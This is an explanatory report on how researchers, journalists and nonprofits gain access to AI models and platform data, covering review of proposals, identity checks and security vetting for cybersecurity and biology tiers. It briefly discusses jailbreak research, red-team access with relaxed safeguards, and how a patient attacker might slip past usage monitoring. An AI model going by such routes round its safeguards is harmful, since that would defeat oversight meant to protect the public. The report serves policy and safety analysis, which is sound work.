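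*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) records that no application had succeeded by mid-September, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. Regulators were asking applicants several rounds of questions before even considering approval. The published figures don't separate nonprofits from universities, so they can't show whether nonprofits do worse. Some nonprofits may never apply because they believe they can't. Bruns' notes list the route as open only to researchers at academic institutions, though the law is broader than that.

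The most detailed account of a rejection comes from academics. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request by two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the first day they could use the portal. The Irish regulator rejected the request on February 19, 2026, for failing five of the seven conditions.

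The applicants all worked full time at universities, but they failed to prove their affiliation because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more detail on their commercial independence, security, choice of data and dates, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data. They had prepared their application to the standards that had worked for their research grants. They now advise treating an application as a legal filing by the institution and involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

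Few small nonprofits have such people. But this was one very early application, submitted before much of the official guidance existed, and Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame. They also defend a high standard of proof, given how sensitive the data can be. Later applicants should at least be able to avoid the language mistake.

### AI model programs

AI companies decide whom to admit to their programs, as companies do under the public-data route, but no law specifies whom they must admit. OpenAI's research credits and Anthropic's discounted lab accounts are open to nonprofits that do research. OpenAI's free accounts are only for academics, while Anthropic's AI for Science program accepts any researcher.

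None of these rules appears to mention journalists, so whether they qualify depends on the program. A newspaper reporter does not meet the affiliation requirement for OpenAI's credits, but could in principle apply to AI for Science with a project that resembles scientific research. A reporter who analyzes spyware might apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but would have to qualify as a security professional.

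Nonprofits, including METR, have received privileged access. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, a condition most newspapers would refuse. There appears to be no public record of an AI company granting or refusing a journalist's application for such access. Journalists may still have applied, since most programs don't report outcomes and an applicant may prefer to keep a refusal private.

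The DSA may soon give outsiders another way to study OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with obligations that apply by January 2027, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then request data on, for instance, how the service moderates content, and a regulator would rule on requests for non-public data. They would get information that OpenAI holds about the service, but not an unreleased or less restricted model to run. Regulators haven't settled how much of a general chatbot the search-engine designation covers.

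### Should companies exclude them?

One argument for excluding journalists and small nonprofits is that they may leak what they receive. Platforms argued during the drafting of the DSA rules that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data. The risk of a leak is still real, since even well-intentioned applicants may have poorly secured computers. But applicants don't need their own secure computers, because the delegated regulation allows a platform or another provider to host the data and let researchers work on it there. AI companies can likewise keep a model on their own servers.

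This solution makes it harder for journalists to protect their sources. Because Anthropic stores prompts to its Mythos models, a reporter who pasted a leaked Anthropic memo into one would be giving the company a copy. An independent host could reduce this problem if Anthropic couldn't read the logs.

A company may also fear hostile publicity. It has good reason to refuse an applicant who plans to publish working instructions for an attack, or to require redactions. Fear of embarrassment is not a good reason, because a large part of the purpose of outside scrutiny is to find what a company would prefer to hide. But a company can describe either worry as a safety concern. The DSA rules address this by letting a regulator decide, and by treating commercial considerations as a reason to change how researchers get the data rather than an automatic reason to withhold it.

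Adversarial scrutiny is valuable, but it doesn't entitle every critic to a model without safeguards, and many investigations don't need one. A reporter who wants to know whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice has to test it with the safeguards on, since they are part of what the reporter is investigating. A useful grant would provide credits for thousands of test conversations and a promise not to suspend the account for running them. The possible harm from such a grant is small. If the harm from misuse were no larger than the expected benefit from legitimate use, refusing the grant would make sense only when misuse was more likely than not.

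The liability argument is stronger, because a freelancer, unlike a university, may be unable to pay damages. But this concern is about resources, so it applies much more to a two-person nonprofit than to a national newspaper with lawyers and insurance. CDT Europe proposed that civil-society organizations apply jointly with each other or with universities, which would let a larger partner supply the contract and the secure computing. It also wanted the rules to bar law enforcement agencies, which might otherwise use research access for surveillance. Both proposals base eligibility on what applicants can guarantee and what they might do with the access, which is a better basis for refusal than whether the applicant is a journalist.

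## How research proposals are reviewed

Eligible applicants still have to convince reviewers that their project deserves access. AI companies generally have their own staff review proposals, while public programs mostly ask other scientists. Some universities run their own competitions.

### What a proposal contains

The NAIRR pilot, the American public computing program, limits proposals to three pages, plus a CV and references. The applicant describes the scientific goal, the computing and any technical support it needs, and the team. Reviewers consider whether the project fits the program's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team has relevant experience and can start soon.

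Reviewers also check the amount requested. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, warn applicants that a reviewer is "effectively grading a math problem". In one of their good examples, a team knows from earlier work that training its model once takes 500 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.) The team plans 40 training runs, so a reviewer can see why it needs the equivalent of 20,000 GPU-hours.

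Another example, which the slides label excellent, requests OpenAI credits for 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. It puts the monthly cost at $1,335, but the correct figure is $1,375. The mistake is small, but it suggests that reviewers can miss errors even in the part of a proposal easiest to check.

NAIRR provides no cash, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants that they should already have funding for the research itself. This suits established labs better than new ones.

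### Company staff

Anthropic judges applications to AI for Science on scientific merit, impact, feasibility and biosecurity. Scientific merit includes the team's credentials in its subject and in AI. Impact means a contribution to foundational research or a clear path to scaling up a practical use. For feasibility, Anthropic considers how useful its model would be to the project, and for biosecurity, whether the work could speed up something harmful.

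Under the official rules, Anthropic gives applications an "objective evaluation" and awards credits to the highest-scoring eligible ones, but it also chooses "in its sole discretion" and its decisions are final. The rules set no weights or pass mark, so a rejected applicant would struggle to show that Anthropic had misapplied the criteria. Anthropic can reasonably reply that the credits are a gift, and that a company might give fewer credits if it had to defend every refusal. The program's help page says there are too many unsuccessful applicants for Anthropic to reply to each one. These applicants therefore don't learn whether to improve their proposals or give up.

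Researchers who win credits must still follow Anthropic's usage policy. One who wins credits to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) could have their account flagged for that work.

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use its next frontier models before release. OpenAI wanted new tests of dangerous abilities and controlled demonstrations of how the models could cause serious harm. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. As of July 2026, the announcement did not identify the reviewers, the selection criteria or a decision date.

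### Public peer review

NAIRR accepts proposals at any time and sends them out for review about once a month. Each proposal gets at least two reviewers, and larger or more complex requests get more. A matching committee then assigns successful projects to specific computers or services, and may change the amount or type of resource. Applicants who only want to test a resource can make a shorter start-up request and get an answer within two weeks.

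*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) comes closest to publishing an award rate. It reports that by April 2025 NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, or at most about 58%. Some of the other requests may still have been under review, so the eventual rate could have been higher. According to MeriTalk, reviewers approved 50 projects in the first round, in 2024, but the program had enough computing resources for only 35. The pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the program, announced a permanent operations center for it.

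The United Kingdom's equivalent, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), reviews proposals for larger awards more thoroughly. For small awards, one member of staff does a light review, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The reviewer asks whether the use of AI is novel, what the project will produce, and how it supports government policy.

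For large awards, applicants review one another's proposals, a system called distributed peer review. Each applicant to the *AI open access call* of 2026 agreed to assess up to five other proposals. The call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five of the largest projects or 160 of the smallest. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) asks reviewers to give each proposal one to five stars and recommends at least 250 words of comments, which go to the applicant unedited. Applicants who don't finish their reviews on time forfeit their own proposals.

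Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. To address this, UKRI (2025) divides applicants into pools and has each person review proposals from a different pool. Because each pool has its own budget, a harsh score doesn't free any computing time for the reviewer. Two applicants from the same institution never receive each other's proposals, and UKRI may reject the application of anyone who consistently gives low scores without justification.

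The table compares the programs. The times are targets from their own guidance, so actual waits may be longer.

| Program | Largest award | Who scores it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science, before the 2026 expansion | $20,000 in credits | Anthropic | Monthly review |
| NAIRR, full request | No fixed limit in 2024 | At least two peer reviewers | Answer within three months, then one to three weeks of setup |
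| AIRR, small award | 10,000 GPU-hours | One member of staff | Access about a month after applying |
| AIRR, large award | 1.4 million GPU-hours | Up to about five other applicants | Just over five weeks from deadline to earliest start |

Peer review is not necessarily slow. Distributed review saves the time it takes to recruit outside reviewers, but applicants have to review each other's proposals.

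An earlier AIRR call also tested projects after approving them. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours but expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. For those who hadn't, the first month served as a trial, and UKRI held back the full award until they had shown that their project worked at scale. A trial like this probably reveals more about feasibility than a few pages of plans.

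### University and consortium competitions

Three of the ten programs in Lavinda's study go through a university or consortium. Toronto awards credits for Claude, Stanford awards credits for Google's cloud, and the Connecticut AI Alliance runs a computing program. Cambridge has also held a competition for time on Dawn, a supercomputer at the university. After a first group of 44 projects, ai@cam invited a second round of applications aimed at health and public services (*AI Research Resource*, 2025).

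A local panel can know the applicants' work and may be able to ask them questions. It can also put some distance between a researcher and the company that supplies the model. But the reviewers may be the applicants' colleagues, collaborators or rivals, and in a small field it is hard to find reviewers who aren't. Local competitions also tend to serve the host's own researchers and priorities. For example, a round on health and public services would have been of little use to a Cambridge researcher with an excellent proposal on AI deception.

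### How far reviewers agree

The best evidence on reviewer agreement comes from studies of grants and conferences in which different people judged the same work. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, with 43 reviewers assessing 25 cancer research applications. The estimated correlation between reviewers' scores for the same application was zero. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

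All 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' study had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had no really weak ones to agree about. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that restricting a sample to the strongest proposals can push measured agreement down to zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can't rank strong proposals reliably, but only weak evidence that they can't recognize bad ones.

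In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave 166 papers from across the full range of submissions to two separate committees, each of which accepted about a quarter. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If both had picked at random, they would have disagreed on about 64. Review was clearly better than chance, but each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

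Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later tracked the papers submitted that year. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with better scores did get more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this again suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work.

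The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) estimated that rerunning the process would change about half the list of accepted papers. They also concluded that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. If the same is true of AI access, selection depends more on luck when a program has ten places for forty good applicants than when it has thirty.

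A small calculation shows how much luck a close decision involves. Suppose the proposal from Inês Duarte, the invented applicant with the infusion pumps, deserves 3.9 stars and a rival's deserves 3.7. Individual reviewers' scores vary around those values with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars. If *k* independent reviewers score each proposal, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(2/*k*). Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, the weaker proposal comes out ahead this often:

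| Reviewers per proposal | True gap of 0.2 stars | True gap of 1 star |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 11% |
| 5 | 35% | 2% |

Reducing the 40% to 5% would take about 87 reviewers per proposal. Adding a few reviewers helps a lot in distinguishing good proposals from mediocre ones, but very little in distinguishing Duarte from a close rival.

These results may not apply exactly to AI access. Reviewers of computing requests may agree more, because checking whether 40 runs at 500 hours each come to 20,000 hours is easier than judging the importance of a cancer study. But a three-page request gives them less information than a finished paper.

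### When the company is also the subject

A company that reviews proposals to study its own models has an interest in the results. Its staff may reject a project likely to embarrass the company, or find a critical proposal less convincing without noticing why. A modest bias would be very hard for outsiders to detect, because reviewers disagree so much about good proposals that any single rejection would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

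Public review reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every resource provider, and both Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the program. Applicants can ask to be hidden from non-government partners, but only if they request only government-funded resources, so a researcher who wants Claude credits to study Claude's failings can't use that option. The company still has less influence than in its own program, because the committee sees proposals only after peer reviewers have selected them. Michael and Middelkoop do not explain whether a provider can refuse a particular project.

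Review criteria can favor questions that are convenient for the developer even when the reviewers are fair. Anthropic's AI for Science program rewards projects in which the company's model is valuable, so a biologist who expects Claude to speed up drug discovery has an easier case to make than one who expects to show that it misreads genetic data. This makes sense for a program meant to advance science with AI, but it would be a poor way to choose projects that evaluate AI. OpenAI's early-access call instead asked for evidence that its models could do harm, though some studies of harm, such as one on whether ChatGPT encourages people to spend too long using it, would have fitted the call less obviously.

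Public bodies also favor certain kinds of research. Applicants for AIRR's small awards must explain how their work supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities, which could be awkward for somebody studying the failures of a government AI project. NAIRR's focus areas suit critics better, since they include improving the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI.

Proposals can also reveal unpublished ideas. Applicants to AI for Science acknowledge that Anthropic may already have developed similar or identical material, and they waive any claims over the similarity. The waiver is legitimate because Anthropic employs many researchers, some of whom will be working on the same ideas as applicants, and without it the company could be sued whenever that happened. But it would also leave an applicant with little recourse if Anthropic had in fact got the idea from the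 proposal.

The UK guidance has stronger written protections. Reviewers must keep proposals confidential, destroy any copies afterwards and not put them into AI tools. However, distributed review shows proposals to other researchers in the same competition, who may be better placed than a company employee to use the ideas. NAIRR publishes the titles and abstracts of successful projects, so the subject of a study can learn about it before it is finished. Applicants can hold back the most original detail, but reviewers may then find the proposal vague.

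### Outside panels, published criteria and lotteries

An outside panel is the most direct remedy for a company's conflict of interest. Independent scientists would judge merit, while the company could keep a veto on stated grounds, such as biosecurity. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, a regulator approves the researcher and a platform can object to a data request only on limited grounds. Some panel members might still depend on AI companies for funding or future jobs, so the panel would need its own conflict-of-interest rules.

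The main objection to having three outsiders read every application is that it would take three times as many hours as having one employee do it. Distributed review shifts that work to applicants, but few people would want to write five careful reviews for a chance at $1,000 in credits. It makes more sense when the reward is a large grant or early access to a model.

Publishing review criteria takes relatively little effort. It helps applicants decide whether to apply and lets outsiders see whether a program rewards critical work. It does much less to make reviews consistent, because the reviewers in Pier and colleagues' study disagreed even though they all had the same instructions. The criteria constrain a company more if it also publishes scores and reasons. Even sending applicants their reviewers' comments, as AIRR does for large awards, lets them spot factual mistakes.

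Funders can use a lottery to decide close cases that reviewers can't settle. UKRI (2025) calls its version partial randomisation. Reviewers first sort proposals into bands. The best proposals are usually funded outright, and others that are good enough enter a random draw. AIRR uses three tiers. It gives computing to the top tier first, by draw if there isn't enough for all of them, then draws from the middle tier until the budget runs out.

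The draw loses little accuracy. In the example above, two reviewers would put Duarte behind her weaker rival 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It also saves reviewers the effort of producing a ranking they can't get right. However, a draw can't correct bias in the earlier sorting. UKRI (2025) analyzed partial randomisation in an environmental science program and found only a small effect on bias, often not statistically significant. A company could still keep out a critic by scoring the critic's proposal below the threshold.

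A lottery also needs a limit on entries. AIRR sets no limit on how many applications one researcher can make for small awards, if each stands alone. A researcher with three qualifying proposals, each with an independent one-in-three chance, would have about a 70% chance of winning at least once. Where the access is dangerous, the body should complete its safety checks before the draw and apply the same standard to everyone in it, so that chance affects only which acceptable applicant gets a place.

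## Identity checks and security screening

Organizations that grant access check that applicants are who they claim to be and that they can keep a dangerous model away from other people. These checks are separate from the proposal review because a good proposal shows that a project is worth supporting but establishes neither of these things. The checks matter most in cybersecurity and biology, where programs relax safeguards as well as giving out credits. The two largest systems, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, are both for cybersecurity.

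### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as a pilot in February 2026, is now part of Daybreak, a group of security products. On August 10, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks that test a system and for research into new vulnerabilities, and it includes models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity.

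Blue relaxes safeguards much less than Red. At its launch, Blue removed the automated filters but left the model's own refusals in place. In the internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits, a Red model completed 95.0%, while adding Blue raised the general model's rate only slightly, to 2.0%. Most defenders rarely need such requests, so the test probably understates how useful Blue is to them.

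Individuals apply to OpenAI through a web form and must be at least 18. At a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. According to a November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, reviewers may ask about the organization's security skills, the defensive work it plans, the account it will use and anything they need to verify the applicant. The page doesn't name the identity documents OpenAI accepts. OpenAI then considers identity, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion presumably favors a maker of widely used software over an equally trustworthy freelancer. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval.

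In August, OpenAI said Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, were available to approved individuals and organizations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledged that some might have Red access as an exception. This restriction matters more now because Blue does not relax the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, so an individual with Blue access who uses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as the public.

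OpenAI also checks how well users protect their accounts. Since September 1, individuals have needed a hardware security key, a small device used to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Even organizations that already have Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the specialized models. OpenAI verifies their security setup first, and programs can reach the model only from approved internet addresses.

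### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program has three tiers. The table is based on the version of the program page that covers Claude Mythos 5.2. That version dates from November 2026 or later. An API key is a password that software uses to reach the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Investigating attacks and confirming flaws | Authorized attacks and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
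| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

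All applicants have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a specialist company, Persona, handles this step. The applicant needs a physical, unexpired government photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, digital driver's licenses, student cards and temporary paper IDs aren't accepted. Someone applying on behalf of an organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

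Organizations that want Red Team Access must then show that they do this kind of work. A company's own testing team, for example, must provide proof of the company's security program, such as a current certificate, and evidence of its testers' skill. It must also name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

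These requirements fit companies better than universities. Inês Duarte's university could apply as an organization, and the program would cover her work on a company's infusion pumps if she did it independently and disclosed the flaws responsibly. But Anthropic lists Red Team evidence only for companies' own testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams, and an academic lab that studies other people's devices isn't clearly any of these. She might therefore get only Defense Access, which would let her confirm a flaw but not develop an exploit for it.

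Applicants attest that the security controls are in place. Anthropic can enforce some of these controls through software. A group of users on its developer platform gets no access until its settings meet the requirements, and if an organization exceeds its user limit, all its users lose access until it is back under the limit. But Anthropic mostly has to take an organization's word that it ran background checks on its staff.

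The risk of theft justifies the strict rules on keys. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens, which work much like API keys, from a chatbot connected to the business software Salesforce and used them to take large volumes of customers' data, as Hurel and colleagues recount. A thief can use a stolen key for at most a week if it expires within that time. Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived keys on December 15, 2026. Anthropic recommends replacing them with a system that issues short-lived credentials automatically, described in its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

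Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of theft. If each user independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, a group of 75 has a 53% annual chance of at least one such loss, compared with 22% for a group of 25.

After approval, Anthropic retains participants' data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review activity that its software flags. The exception is for organizations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would help a testing firm whose prompts contain a client's unrepaired security flaws, since someone who stole the data could use it to attack the client.

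Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. The program page doesn't specify what the government examines or whether it can veto an applicant. Partners in Project Glasswing could move into this tier without a new approval for the models they already used.

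In an October 2026 version of the page, Anthropic gave five kinds of reason for refusing an organization:

- Its main business may fall outside defense.
- Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organization is or what it does.
- The legal environment where it operates may create a risk that someone diverts the model's abilities or compels the organization to share access.
- It may mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who could pass on the abilities or use them for something else.
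- It may not meet the higher requirements of the tier it wants.

The third and fourth reasons concern what other people might do, so they can exclude an honest and competent organization. Anthropic can reasonably argue that an organization's good intentions offer little protection if a government can order it to hand over its access. The later version of the page no longer includes the list. Anthropic may still apply the same criteria, but applicants who read only the current page have less idea of why it might refuse them.

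### Programs for biology

Companies publish much less about how they vet biologists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, in a version from about May 2026, is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. An institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use biology, which is research that could help treat or cause disease. The model still blocks help with weapons, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

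OpenAI doesn't specify what would prove that an institution's biosafety is good enough. Approval from a biosafety committee, a local panel that oversees risky laboratory work, would be an obvious choice. But Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues point out in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that the main US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept grants from the National Institutes of Health. A private lab may therefore have excellent safety practices but no committee to vouch for them.

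Anthropic's program is harder still to assess from outside. In its August 2026 announcement of more support for scientists, Anthropic said its public Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. It also said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for people in the life sciences, and had enrolled the first participants. This appears to be the Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, describes as invite-only. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what biosafety evidence it wants. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the safeguards on biology unchanged.

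*BioTIER*, a more detailed proposal, would reserve some material for verified scientists, including general methods for engineering viruses. Even these scientists would face extra restrictions on the most heavily regulated pathogens. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions from everyone except researchers who test whether developers have removed the relevant knowledge from a model, and those researchers would need additional in-depth vetting.

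Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar system for the data used to train biological models. It has five levels, and the vast majority of biological data would sit at the lowest, with no restrictions. As the risk rises, users would need to prove their identity, then get approval for a particular use, and finally pass screening before working with the data. At the two highest levels, they would work on secure computers and could not take the raw data away. The same approach could work for models, because a student with a routine question would not face the same checks as a researcher studying more transmissible viruses.

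### What the checks can establish

Each check gives evidence about something different, and a company that asks for all of them can still accept the wrong person.

| Check | What it helps establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | The applicant is a particular real person | Who uses the account later |
| Business registration | The organization legally exists | Whether it does the work it describes |
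| Certificates and past test reports | The applicant has relevant skills | Whether the next target has given permission |
| Hardware keys and short-lived credentials | Outsiders will struggle to take over the account | Whether the owner will share access willingly |
| Background checks | Searches found no disqualifying record | Whether someone will offend for the first time |
| Monitoring | What the account asks the model to do | Why, and what happens to the answers |

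*BioTIER* lists four difficulties with verifying biologists, and they apply to cybersecurity too. One is that users may share their credentials. A professor could pass every check and then let a visiting student use the account. Hardware keys make this inconvenient, but the professor can hand over the key or type in the student's questions. Limiting access to named users, as Anthropic does in its higher tiers, at least makes it clear who is responsible.

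Spoofing, or faking an identity, is harder when a check requires a live selfie and a physical document, because a thief can't pass with only a scan of someone's passport. Faking an organization may be easier in some places than faking a person, because anyone can register a company. Anthropic requires small testing firms without stronger evidence to have existed for a minimum period, which at least slows this down.

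Oversight frameworks and the capacity to monitor users also vary, a concern raised in BioTIER. A biosafety committee in one country may inspect laboratories and suspend researchers, while a body with the same name elsewhere may do little more than sign forms. A company that accepts both approvals at face value will let some risky applicants through, but if it accepts only institutions it knows well, it will turn away good scientists at the others.

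Intent is the hardest thing to check, because a malicious applicant can have a real passport, a real job and excellent computer security. Checking these excludes impostors and careless users, but someone who plans to misuse a model has good reason to prepare an application that will pass. Asking applicants to describe their project and sign a promise to follow the rules may reveal an inconsistency, but they can lie in both.

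Identity checks can be worthwhile even if they reveal nothing about intent. Someone who has shown a passport knows that the police could find them, which may deter some misuse. Checks also make it harder for a banned person to return under a new name. How much harm this prevents is a separate question.

Monitoring provides better evidence of intent than screening, because it shows what people do after they get access. If a user approved to defend a hospital starts asking how to break into a bank, the company has good reason to investigate. But monitoring can miss a patient attacker who takes a harmless-looking answer and finishes the work elsewhere.

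### Background checks, clearances and work on site

Outside evaluators can get access that ordinary approved users never have, including to the numbers inside a model. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues reported finding no shared international standard for checking these evaluators, and described access decisions as "ad hoc". Their report, published by RUSI with support from Google, draws on 39 experts and three workshops.

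Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access to a model contributes to various security risks. Query-only access is rated high only for jailbreaks. The ability to read a model's internals is rated high for theft of the model and accidental exposure. The ability to change the internals gets the most high ratings, including for tampering with the model and harmful use of its abilities. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings are based on expert judgment and published cases, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

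The report recommends security screening of the evaluator's staff to reduce the risk of theft. A background check, which typically looks for criminal convictions and false claims about past jobs, makes sense for someone who could copy a model worth billions of dollars. To guard against accidents and stolen credentials, the report also recommends training, secure environments from which nobody can export files, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins.

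A government clearance goes further, because officials investigate a person's history, often including their finances and foreign contacts, before trusting them with secrets. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers could base tiers of access on "clearance or scope of evaluation", which could let evaluators without a clearance qualify. This matters because clearances take a long time to get and governments usually reserve them for their own citizens. They are most clearly justified when the test uses classified information, such as details of a weapon.

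Developers can also make evaluators work on site, as OpenAI has begun to do with Apollo Research and Transluce. The developer then controls the computers and the building and can see what visitors do, which may reduce the need to trust each evaluator's own equipment. But visitors may learn about unreleased products from conversations and meetings. They also have to travel, which is difficult for a small organization or for someone with children at home.

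Contracts, such as METR's non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, cover some of the remaining risks. Hurel and colleagues recommend further terms that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report any breach, and tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. They also suggest protecting evaluators from liability for good-faith research. Without that protection, an evaluator might avoid the most revealing tests for fear of a lawsuit.

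No public rule requires a person to pass a background check before seeing a model's internals. Anthropic, however, requires organizations to attest to background checks before their staff can use a model for authorized attacks, even though those users send only queries. This is reasonable because a tester using a model with relaxed safeguards could immediately attack a hospital. Companies should base screening on what a person could do with the access, not on its depth alone.

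### The costs to researchers

The checks can delay access by days or weeks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but Red Team reviews are running past their two-week target because of high demand, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. In the meantime, Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. These waits are fairly short for research. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the National Institutes of Health's committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and recommend that governments guarantee a fast response.

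Identity checks also create a privacy risk, because researchers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. When Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried about what else the company might do with their data. Anthropic says it uses the documents only for verification and legal or safety obligations, and never to train models. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them if it receives a valid legal demand. Keeping the images with a specialist may be safer than having every AI company store its own copies, but it also makes the specialist a more attractive target for thieves.

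Honest applicants can also fail a check. Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired documents, wrong registration numbers and technical faults among the causes. Most people can fix these by trying again, and anyone who runs out of attempts can contact the company. A better photo won't help somebody whose only current ID is digital or a temporary paper document. The name on an applicant's evidence must also match the name Anthropic is verifying, which is awkward for researchers who publish under another name.

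In an earlier version of the program page, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Approval applies to only one account, so a researcher with access through an employer's account would still face the usual safeguards on a personal one. OpenAI and Anthropic could help outsiders judge these problems by publishing how many applicants fail at each step and how many of them later succeed. A high success rate on the second attempt would suggest that bad photographs caused most of the failures.

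## Researchers who work under pseudonyms

Some researchers do all their public work under a pseudonym. If they must pass an identity check to get a less restricted model, they have to trust a company with the link between that pseudonym and their legal name.

Researchers have various reasons for keeping their pseudonyms separate from their legal names. An employee may want to publish without asking their employer's permission, or to criticize an AI company that might one day hire them. A researcher on a work visa may avoid anything that could complicate its renewal. Others fear harassment or a government that punishes critics. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that anonymity is particularly important to marginalized groups and people under authoritarian surveillance.

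Security researchers also worry about lawsuits. Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), 16 interviewees said it was risky to work for a program that hadn't promised to refrain from legal action against them. Eight recalled legal action against bug hunters.

Researchers often use a pseudonym simply because that was the custom where they started. Janus, a pseudonymous alignment researcher, first appeared in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, according to the profile *Janus*.

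### Findings published under a handle

In 2020 someone using the pseudonym nostalgebraist posted a method called the logit lens on LessWrong. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. It does this by multiplying the output by a matrix, which gives a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final one from layer to layer.

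Nostalgebraist reported in 2021 that the method failed on another family of models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found more failures. In two models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input word. The method remained in use despite these limits, and Okada, Sakai and Watanabe call it a standard tool in *LensLapse* (2026).

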